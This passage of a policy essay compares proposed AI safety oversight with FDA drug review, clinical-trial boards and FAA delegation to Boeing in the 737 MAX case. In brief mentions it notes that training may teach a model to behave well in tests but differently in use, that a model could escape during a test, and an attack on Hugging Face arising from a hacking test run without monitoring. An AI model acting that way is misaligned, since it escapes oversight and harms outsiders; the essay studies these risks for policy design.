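Many large trials have a third check, a data safety board. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) describes it as a group of experts, separate from the trial team, that studies the results as they accumulate and advises the company. The board knows who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, which doctors and patients usually don't. FDA rules require such a board only for emergency research on patients who can't consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

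After the trials, the company submits its full results and asks the FDA for permission to sell the drug. At this stage, if the FDA does not respond, the company cannot sell it.

| Body | Question it answers | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, before and during trials | Is the drug safe enough to test on people, and is the trial sound? | Animal results, the trial plan and safety reports | The trial |
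| Institutional review board | Does the trial treat its participants ethically? | The trial plan, consent forms and reports of problems | The trial, at the sites it oversees |
| Data safety board | Do the results so far justify continuing? | Results for each treatment group | Nothing; it advises the company |
| FDA, after trials | Does the drug work, and do its benefits outweigh its risks? | All the trial results and manufacturing data | Sale of the drug |

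The bodies that judge a medicine mostly decide different questions, which limits how far one can rely on another. A review board's approval of a trial gives the FDA very little basis for deciding whether to allow sales. An AI safety committee and an AI regulator would both decide whether a model was safe enough to release, so each would find it easier to defer to the other.

A data safety board can also make a trial more likely to continue. The FDA Law Blog notes that a board may recommend continuing despite a serious risk that the company has reported to the FDA, because the board can weigh the risk against early signs of benefit that nobody else has seen. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* says the FDA can ask for the board's minutes when the trial ends.

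### How well the review boards work

In 2008, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made up a fictitious medical device to test how carefully commercial review boards checked proposals. Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators forged a researcher's credentials and wrote to three boards, chosen because they required little paperwork.

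One board approved the trial unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes called the device "probably very safe". An employee of another board called the proposal "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The board that approved the device had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared it for sale. A search of the agency's online database would have exposed the lie. The board seems to have relied on an FDA review that never took place.

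Three boards that required little paperwork can't represent the thousands in the country, and a new drug would also have needed FDA clearance before any trial. But boards disagree about real research too. Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one observational health study for review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. All 43 applied the same federal rules, but one exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Safety committees at rival AI developers would probably differ more, because each would work from its own company's framework.

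A company that dislikes one ethics committee's decision can try another. The FDA considered making companies tell each committee about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006. Managers at an AI developer have no second internal safety committee to turn to, but under the FRONTIER Act they could choose among several licensed verifiers.

Competition has already changed the market for ethics reviews. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards, which belong to no research institution, made up only 2% of active boards, but the share of new-drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting universities. Two firms with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of all new-drug research.

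Independent boards are popular partly because they are fast. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards pay their members and may meet several times a week, while the institutional boards rely heavily on unpaid members with other jobs, much as OpenAI's safety committee relies on part-time directors.

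Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed could distract independent boards from possible harm to participants. That worry is reasonable, but universities also have conflicts of interest because they earn money from research. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of academic board members with a conflict of interest had voted on a proposal it affected. Some commercial boards forbid members to own shares in the company and keep its sales staff out of meetings. A developer could likewise bar safety committee members from owning its shares.

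Nobody has measured how well any board protects people, so nobody knows whether commercial boards do it better or worse than the others. Federal inspectors check whether boards follow the rules, but they visit few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering about 13% of the organisations that run boards. The health department's research office averaged seven inspections a year.

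The government has since discussed ways to measure the boards' effectiveness but had not adopted any by December 2025, according to GAO. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

Half a century after Congress mandated these committees, there is good evidence that they follow procedures and almost none about how much harm they prevent. If lawmakers mandate AI safety committees, they should decide at the start how to test them. As GAO did with its fake device, a regulator could send committees a test report with a known flaw, such as a time limit that is too short, and count how many notice it.

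### The FDA's speed, staff and fees

Citeline's *User Fees* puts the median review of a new product at 11.8 months in the FDA's drugs centre and 10.6 months in its biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines. Newer models would overtake many frontier models in less time than that. But most of the delay in bringing a drug to market comes from the years of trials before the application.

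The FDA manages this with resources that AI regulators lack. Its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts 5,153 full-time posts supporting drug review, at a cost of about $1.76 billion, whereas CAISI's budget would pay for about 43 people.

Drug companies' fees covered 77% of that cost. Across the whole agency, fees make up $3.6 billion of the $7.1 billion budget for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The FDA also negotiates review-time goals with the manufacturers every five years, and Congress then approves the agreement.

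Drug companies pay fees to the FDA and help set its deadlines, which gives them opportunities to influence it. But the fees give the FDA less reason to be lenient than a commercial verifier would have. A company can't choose another regulator for US approval, and it pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Most of the fee money comes from annual charges on drugs already on sale. A formula sets the total amount collected, so approving one more drug barely changes the agency's income.

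The deadlines may do more harm than the money. The American Action Forum's *Primer* credits the fee agreements with making reviews shorter and more predictable. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions clustered just before deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Their data from advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation.

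The researchers could not randomly assign drugs to deadlines, so part of the pattern may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later. Faster approval also saves lives. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

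For AI, this supports letting a regulator extend a deadline when a test result is in dispute. It gives weaker support for having no deadline, because a regulator that never had to decide could block a useful model by doing nothing.

The FDA's power over a drug also weakens after approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of 85 studies. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition that the developer finish its tests later should expect many of those tests to go unfinished too, unless it could withdraw the model when the results didn't arrive.

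### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab went through every stage of this system, and the bodies that judged it disagreed. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials with about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials after an independent data monitoring committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. Later that year Biogen analysed more of the data and concluded that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other.

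In November 2020, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts for advice on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Ten of the eleven voted that it was not reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. Aducanumab cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to slow the disease. It had not asked the panel about approval on that basis.

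Three of the advisers resigned. In 2022, staff of two House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. The company gave up the drug in 2024. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline in a large trial. That supports the agency's theory about plaques, but it doesn't show that aducanumab helped patients.

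A regulator with thousands of experts and a full veto can therefore still approve a product on thin evidence. The data monitoring committee and the advisory panel could not prevent the approval because they only gave advice. But outsiders could see the advisers' votes and the internal disagreements, and used this record to hold the agency to account. OpenAI's safety committee leaves no comparable public record of its votes or disagreements.

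### Where frontier models differ from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. A company that needs approval has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to behave well because it will need approval again for its next product. Frontier developers also depend on regularly releasing new products, so this incentive would apply to them.

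Other conditions fit AI less well. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Developers keep adjusting a model, and customers can train it further or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes made it a new product.

Drug trials also have endpoints that everyone agrees on beforehand. The FDA could have objected to the hypothetical developer's time limit as a design flaw before the test began. It would probably have objected to the small sample as well. If the twenty networks are a fair sample, breaking into nine is consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 66%, at 95% confidence, so the test can't show whether the model is above or below the company's limit of 50%. With 2,000 networks and the same success rate, the range would shrink to between 43% and 47%.

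Developers can increase the sample size fairly cheaply, because simulated networks cost much less than patients. Interpreting the score is harder. Late-stage drug trials can count deaths or cases of liver damage, but breaking into simulated networks is a surrogate for the harm that matters, an attack on real ones. Nobody has the data to say how well success in simulation predicts such an attack. Almost every test of catastrophic risk from AI has this problem, as did the plaque measurements for aducanumab.

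Testers may also look for the wrong dangers. Doctors have known for decades that drugs can damage the liver, so they check it. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests run on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell add that training may teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use.

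The most serious difference between drug trials and AI tests may be who gets hurt. Drug trials begin with fewer than 100 people and grow to a few thousand, all of whom have agreed to take part, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Copying the review board system wouldn't have protected it, because the boards look after research participants. Under FDA rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. An AI committee would need nearly the opposite instruction, to put harm to outsiders first.

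A drug that fails its trials also does little harm in storage, while an unreleased model can be stolen or escape during a test. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider requiring approval for large training runs and data centres, as some of the licensing proposals do.

### Replies from defenders of the analogy

Supporters of FDA-style regulation answer several of these objections. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed that they were safe and effective. Tutt saw the fact that algorithms are hard to understand as a reason to create an expert agency. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, compares the most capable models to the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and recommends checks throughout development and use.

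Medical device regulation partly solves the problem of changing models. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A company that makes software for reading scans can say in advance how it will retrain the software and what accuracy each new version must reach. It can then update the product within those limits without applying again. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates and require a new application for a large gain in ability. This would be harder than for scan-reading software, because a general-purpose model has no single measure of accuracy.

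Drug law also addresses the objection that harm can occur before release, because companies need permission to test drugs as well as to sell them. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to file a plan for any test of hacking ability, including how it will confine and monitor the model. The developer could start after 30 days if the regulator raised no objection. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose that its monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. One plan could cover a whole series of tests, since waiting a month before each one would be impractical for a company that runs them constantly.

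The lack of well-understood tests is the hardest objection to answer. Defenders can argue that uncertainty justifies putting the burden of proof on the developer, as some of the licensing bills would. But if no existing test can prove a model safe, the regulator must either refuse every model or accept weak evidence. Under pressure from industry and users, it would probably accept the weak evidence.

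Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch, along with the difficulty of enforcement, the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, but they don't think it is permanent. The FDA gained its veto over drugs gradually. A 1906 law let the government act only against products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. The tests improved as the agency's powers grew, partly because companies needed results that would satisfy it.

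That history supports starting with reports and inspections and adding a veto as the tests improve. But Congress tended to act after disasters. The 1930s law followed more than 100 deaths from a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to learn from them, in which case strict rules would have to come first.

*Certified Safe*, which also favours prior approval, bases most of its detailed scheme on aircraft certification instead. Aviation regulators can't crash thousands of planes to measure how often a design fails, so they examine the design and the maker's tests as the work proceeds.

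## Aircraft: company employees certifying on the regulator's behalf

US aviation law, like drug law, requires prior approval. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. But the FAA lets selected employees of Boeing and other manufacturers decide on its behalf whether most parts of a design meet federal rules.

### How the FAA delegates its findings

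A manufacturer has to show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Congress lets the FAA delegate those findings to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and a company's specialists usually know their own systems better than an official could.

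*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some employed by the manufacturer and others independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the agency authorises a company instead, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses which of its employees make the findings.

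Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees around the time of the 737 MAX. It appointed, paid and supervised them, and they communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. The FAA wanted this arrangement to reduce questions from individual designees, but it also made it harder for a worried designee to reach the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees once expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

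The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 designees, and six of the engineers were senior.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. These counts weight minor and critical tasks equally, so they don't show how many of the important decisions Boeing's employees made.

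### The software that the FAA did not understand

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

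This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated it to Boeing's designees. The table draws on the House committee's account.

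| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and finds the result "catastrophic" | No sign that designees who knew of the test told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; a designee agrees | No sign that the designee told the agency |
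| December 2015 | A designee asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that makes MCAS stronger at low speeds | FAA test pilots find out, but two other FAA offices that need to know do not |
| June 2016 | A designee asks whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing |

The most serious omission concerned the redesign of MCAS. Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The office agreed, unaware that the software had become more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's designees learned of the redesign only after the first crash, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans.

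Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that staff at the 2013 meeting had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee points out that, according to the same record, the staff would use the name inside the company and describe the software differently to outsiders.

Designees had asked about both the sensor and repeated activation, the two problems behind the crashes, but they asked their colleagues at Boeing rather than the FAA. Boeing made minor adjustments in response to the question about repeated activation and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". No rule specifically required designees to report such concerns to the FAA, and the committee accepts that they did not always break a rule by staying silent.

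### Pressure on designees and on the FAA

In 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), takes no position on whether delegation is desirable, but recommends examining whether a less bureaucratic Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) process would remove barriers to communication. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the experts found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the plane, and found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some designees.

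The House committee, drawing on that review, considers it likely that if FAA engineers had known the details of MCAS, they would have seen that it could overpower the plane's other controls, though this is easier to say in hindsight. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell the other offices, so the agency's ignorance was partly its own fault.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) describes a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and concludes that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. An aircraft can pass every required check and still be unsafe if the rules don't cover its new features.

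The best evidence on pressure comes from Boeing's own survey of its designees in November 2016, in which more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had felt it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, schedules and their dual role, among other things. The survey also found that 29% feared the consequences of reporting pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report it, but people who know how to report pressure may still be too afraid to do so.

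About two-thirds of the designees seem not to have taken part, and they may have felt less pressure than the participants. But even if none of them felt any, roughly 200 designees did, or about one in seven of the total.

The FAA's own staff reported pressure too. A contractor surveyed the agency's safety employees between October 2019 and February 2020. In the aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Among all respondents, 69% were comfortable reporting concerns. Only a quarter of the 7,147 employees responded, so these percentages are rough.

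Ending delegation would not have removed Boeing's influence. When the FAA was certifying the 787, an earlier Boeing plane, an FAA engineer proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries in case they caught fire. According to a former colleague's testimony, FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's designees, who approved the batteries without a container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required one. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced even the FAA's own simulator tests of the corrected MAX after the crashes, which measured how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

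### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA may not delegate findings on certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve each designee the manufacturer selects. The law forbids supervisors to interfere with designees' work and imposes civil penalties for violations.

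These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but designees are still on the manufacturer's payroll. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough.

The law also could not quickly supply the FAA with experts. Two months after it passed, the inspector general found that the agency still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's designees and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

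The FAA seems to have since taken back some of the critical work. In August 2026 it certified the MAX-7, another version of the plane. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical or novel areas. The certification took almost a decade, but not all of that time can be attributed to closer review, because Boeing also had to redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines.

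### Who signs for each finished plane

Besides an approved design, each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. But Boeing's designees continued to make findings about designs.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) returned part of this power to Boeing. The company and the agency began issuing certificates for some planes in alternate weeks, which gave FAA inspectors more time to watch the planes being built. Funk (2026) reports that the inspectors and the company reached similar findings. On July 20, 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes.

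Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate, and a regulator could test an AI developer's evaluators the same way. But Boeing's employees knew the FAA would compare their findings with its own, so they may have been more careful than usual. The FAA's announcement also includes no figures.

Government certification does not guarantee a safe plane either. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. When that plane left the factory, the FAA rather than Boeing was issuing the airworthiness certificates for every new MAX.

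### The case for keeping delegation

Flying is very safe, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in this. It cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. Another panel, which the transportation secretary set up after the crashes, found the certification system effective. It wanted to keep delegation but protect designees from undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

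This record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with safe flying, but it is weaker evidence for ODA in particular. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those flights were in planes designed before ODA took full effect in 2009. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve some of the credit. Regulators grounded two Boeing models developed under ODA, the 787 and the 737 MAX, over safety problems. But the House committee investigated only Boeing's unit, and other manufacturers' units may work better.

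The staffing argument is harder to answer. To replace Boeing's 1,500 designees with officials, the FAA would have needed an office more than 30 times as large, and many of the recruits would have had to come from Boeing. But it only needed enough experienced engineers to keep control of MCAS and a few other critical systems. CAISI's entire budget would pay for about as many people as the FAA had overseeing Boeing.

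### How a designee differs from a safety committee

Boeing's designees and OpenAI's safety committee can both refuse to approve their own company's products, but their approvals have different legal effects.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Boeing's designees |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they act for | The OpenAI Foundation | The FAA |
| Who selects them | The Foundation's board | Boeing, now with the FAA's approval |
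| What they judge | Whether a model is safe enough, even if it meets the company's thresholds | Whether a design complies with FAA rules |
| What their approval does | Lets the company go ahead | Counts as a government finding |
| Who can take away their authority | The Foundation's board, which must notify California of material changes | The FAA |

When OpenAI's committee approves a model, the government has not endorsed it, and a regulator could still object. A designee's approval, by contrast, helps the manufacturer obtain a federal certificate that airlines and passengers rely on. Boeing's designees therefore fit the strict sense of delegation much better than a safety committee does. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers fall in between, since they would have a government licence but only make recommendations.

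Acting for the state gives designees some advantages. Congress can punish managers who interfere with them. The FAA can remove a designee who does the job badly, though it rarely does, and one removal took more than three years.

The disadvantage is that a designee has a narrower job than a committee member. The designee who worried about repeated activation in 2016 raised the concern inside the company, much as a committee member might have. Boeing replied that the software broke no requirement, which leaves someone whose task is to check compliance with little basis for objecting further. A committee with OpenAI's powers could have held back the plane because it seemed dangerous.

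A legislature could turn a safety committee into a designated unit with a single clause that treats the committee's approval as the regulator's own. In the hypothetical case, the committee's acceptance of a score of nine out of twenty would then count as the government's finding, even if no official had asked about the time limit. To avoid repeating the FAA's mistake, the regulator would have to judge the most dangerous capabilities itself, let any employee with doubts contact it directly, and require notice of significant changes after testing.

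## How the cases bear on expertise, speed, accountability and capture

Whether a committee or a regulator makes the better decision depends on who appoints each, what each sees and what each can stop. The table compares the main arrangements in force or drafted by lawmakers.

| Case | Who decides | Who appoints them | What they see | What they can stop | Time limit | What the public sees | Who can appeal |
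|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Directors of the Foundation | The Foundation's board | What the company's directors receive, plus safety information | Releases and, on paper, development | None | No decisions or reasons | Nobody, though two states can sue |
| White House accord | Managers, with a board committee overseeing | The company | Test results and audits | Committee: nothing specified | None | Nothing required | Nobody |
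| June 2026 executive order | The developer; officials only review | The president appoints the reviewers | Models that developers volunteer | Nothing under the order | 30 days | No findings | Nobody |
| Romney bill | Head of a federal office | The president and Senate | The developer's test results | Release | 90 days for a first review | Yearly totals, sent to Congress | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | The president and Senate | Verifiers' reports | Development, release and internal use | 45 days for a provisional order | Redacted verifiers' reports | The developer |
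| California | Managers | The company | Whatever they ask for | Their own models | None | Frameworks and test summaries | Nobody, though the state can sue |
| European Union | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | EU governments and Parliament appoint the Commission | A report on each model; the model itself on demand | Availability in the EU | None | Some summaries | The developer |
| Drug trials | An ethics committee | A hospital, university or review company | The trial plan and consent forms | The trial | None | Very little | Nobody, but a company can try another committee |
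| Drug sales | FDA officials | The government | All trial results | Sale | Negotiated goals, often 10 months | Reviews and advisers' votes | The company |
| Aircraft designs | The FAA, or Boeing's designees acting for it | The government; Boeing, with FAA approval | Designs and test results | Certification | None | Certificates, but few findings | The manufacturer |

Among these cases, only drug and aircraft law requires a company to get permission before selling a product. OpenAI's committee has wider formal powers than the officials who review models under the executive order, but it tells the public just as little about its decisions.

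### Knowing the model and knowing the threat

Inspectors who work for a company can find things that government inspectors miss. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an American drug company whose headquarters sent three inspectors to its Australian plant twice a year. They arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance.

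Company inspectors can also test staff with planted defects. One quality manager suspected that if a test showed a drug at 80% strength, laboratory staff would assume the result was a mistake and record 100%. The manager therefore sometimes slipped in weak samples to see whether anyone reported them. An internal auditor at an AI developer could similarly give testers a model with a hidden ability that the auditor already knows about and see whether they find it.

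This is evidence for full-time inspectors, not for committees of part-time directors. It comes mostly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in a few industries more than 30 years ago, and executives had reason to praise their own inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that companies may be more capable than governments of regulating company conduct without being more willing to do it.

Regulators know things that internal committees may not. They have access to secret intelligence, and they can introduce a good safeguard they saw at one developer to others. They also haven't spent months on the model, so they may question assumptions that its makers no longer notice.

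A regulator's independence is of little use without expertise, however. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) cites a government audit of meat inspection. The Agriculture Department had inspectors in every plant it regulated, but they typically lacked the expertise to judge the plants' plans for controlling bacteria.

AI can't yet make up for a shortage of evaluators. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Committees and regulators will therefore compete for the same small group of evaluators. If a law requires both bodies but pays for only one set of experts, the second body will probably adopt the first one's conclusions.

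### How far models advance during a review

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a review of t months.

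| Period | Length | Growth in the best models' time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Longest review under the executive order | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| First review under the Romney bill | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| Longest gap between verifiers' reports under the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| The FDA's usual target for a new drug | 10 months | 6.9 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put growth over ten months between 5.8 and 8.5 times. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

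These figures describe newer models, and the model under review doesn't change while it waits. If every developer faced a ten-month review, the models on sale would be ten months behind the best laboratory models but would keep improving at the same rate. A developer that faced no review, perhaps in another country, could sell a much more capable model in the meantime.

Growth of 6.9 times also doesn't make a model 6.9 times as useful or as dangerous. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do less well at tasks that need judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

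METR's trend is therefore a poor guide to how much customers lose by waiting for a model. It may be a better guide to the danger from hacking, because it is easy to check whether a model has broken into a network.

Fast progress is a stronger argument against slow rule-making than against a review of one model. If a regulator took ten months to approve a test made up of twenty simulated networks, new models might by then be able to break into all of them. A committee could replace its company's test in a week. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator can also move faster when it approves rules for one company at a time, because it doesn't have to worry about setting a precedent for the rest. An AI regulator could update tests between releases this way.

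### Whom each body has to answer to

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If a law required such a company to have a safety committee but did not change those duties, the committee's members would have to justify an expensive delay as good for the business in the long run. OpenAI's agreements avoid this problem by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety questions.

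Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance profit against a public purpose. But under Delaware law, generally only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance. Someone who lives near a power station that an attacker could target with the help of the company's model has no such right.

A regulator's duties come from a statute, and legislators can question its officials in public. But the right to appeal usually belongs to companies, as it does under the Romney bill, and not to the people an approval might harm.

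Secrecy makes both internal safety committees and external regulators harder to hold to account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

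METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, which nobody can tell for decisions by OpenAI's committee or the White House's reviewers. A law could require committees and regulators to publish a similar list with each decision. This would usually reveal little to competitors or attackers, though METR found some redactions hard to describe safely.

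There is a good argument for keeping some internal reports private. In 1978 the FDA required laboratories that test drugs to have quality assurance units. Companies argued that the units would be less frank if officials could read their findings, and the FDA agreed not to ask for those findings in routine inspections.

Ayres and Braithwaite would keep internal reports private only while managers follow their advice. If managers overruled the compliance director, the director would have to tell the regulator or face prosecution. Under this rule, OpenAI could have kept its committee's two requests for delay private if managers accepted them, but the regulator would have learned of a refusal. The rule would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because there is no sign that managers overruled anyone on the committee.

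### Who can influence a committee or a regulator

The best-known theory of capture comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. Companies try to direct the government's power to compel people, which they lack themselves. They especially want barriers to new competitors, which they prefer to a cash subsidy because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer. They often succeed because each company has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little to study the issue.

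One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. On this theory, leading AI developers should want licensing, but Altman's change of mind between 2023 and 2025 counts against that. Stigler also recognised that delay is costly for the regulated industry, and cited an estimate that federal reviews had raised the price of natural gas by 5% to 6%. Delay may cost AI developers more, because their products go out of date quickly.

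Carrigan and Coglianese discuss broader weaknesses of the theory in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Within about a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and had adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler's statistics also have other explanations. He attributed stricter limits on truck weights in states with short railway journeys, where trucks competed most with trains, to the railways' influence. But those states may have had more people living near the roads, which made heavy trucks more dangerous.

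The economist Sam Peltzman proposed a milder version of capture theory, in which regulators seek support from consumers as well as companies. Under this theory, rules can improve safety and still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of FDA approval, whose high cost is much easier for established drug makers to bear than for small ones.

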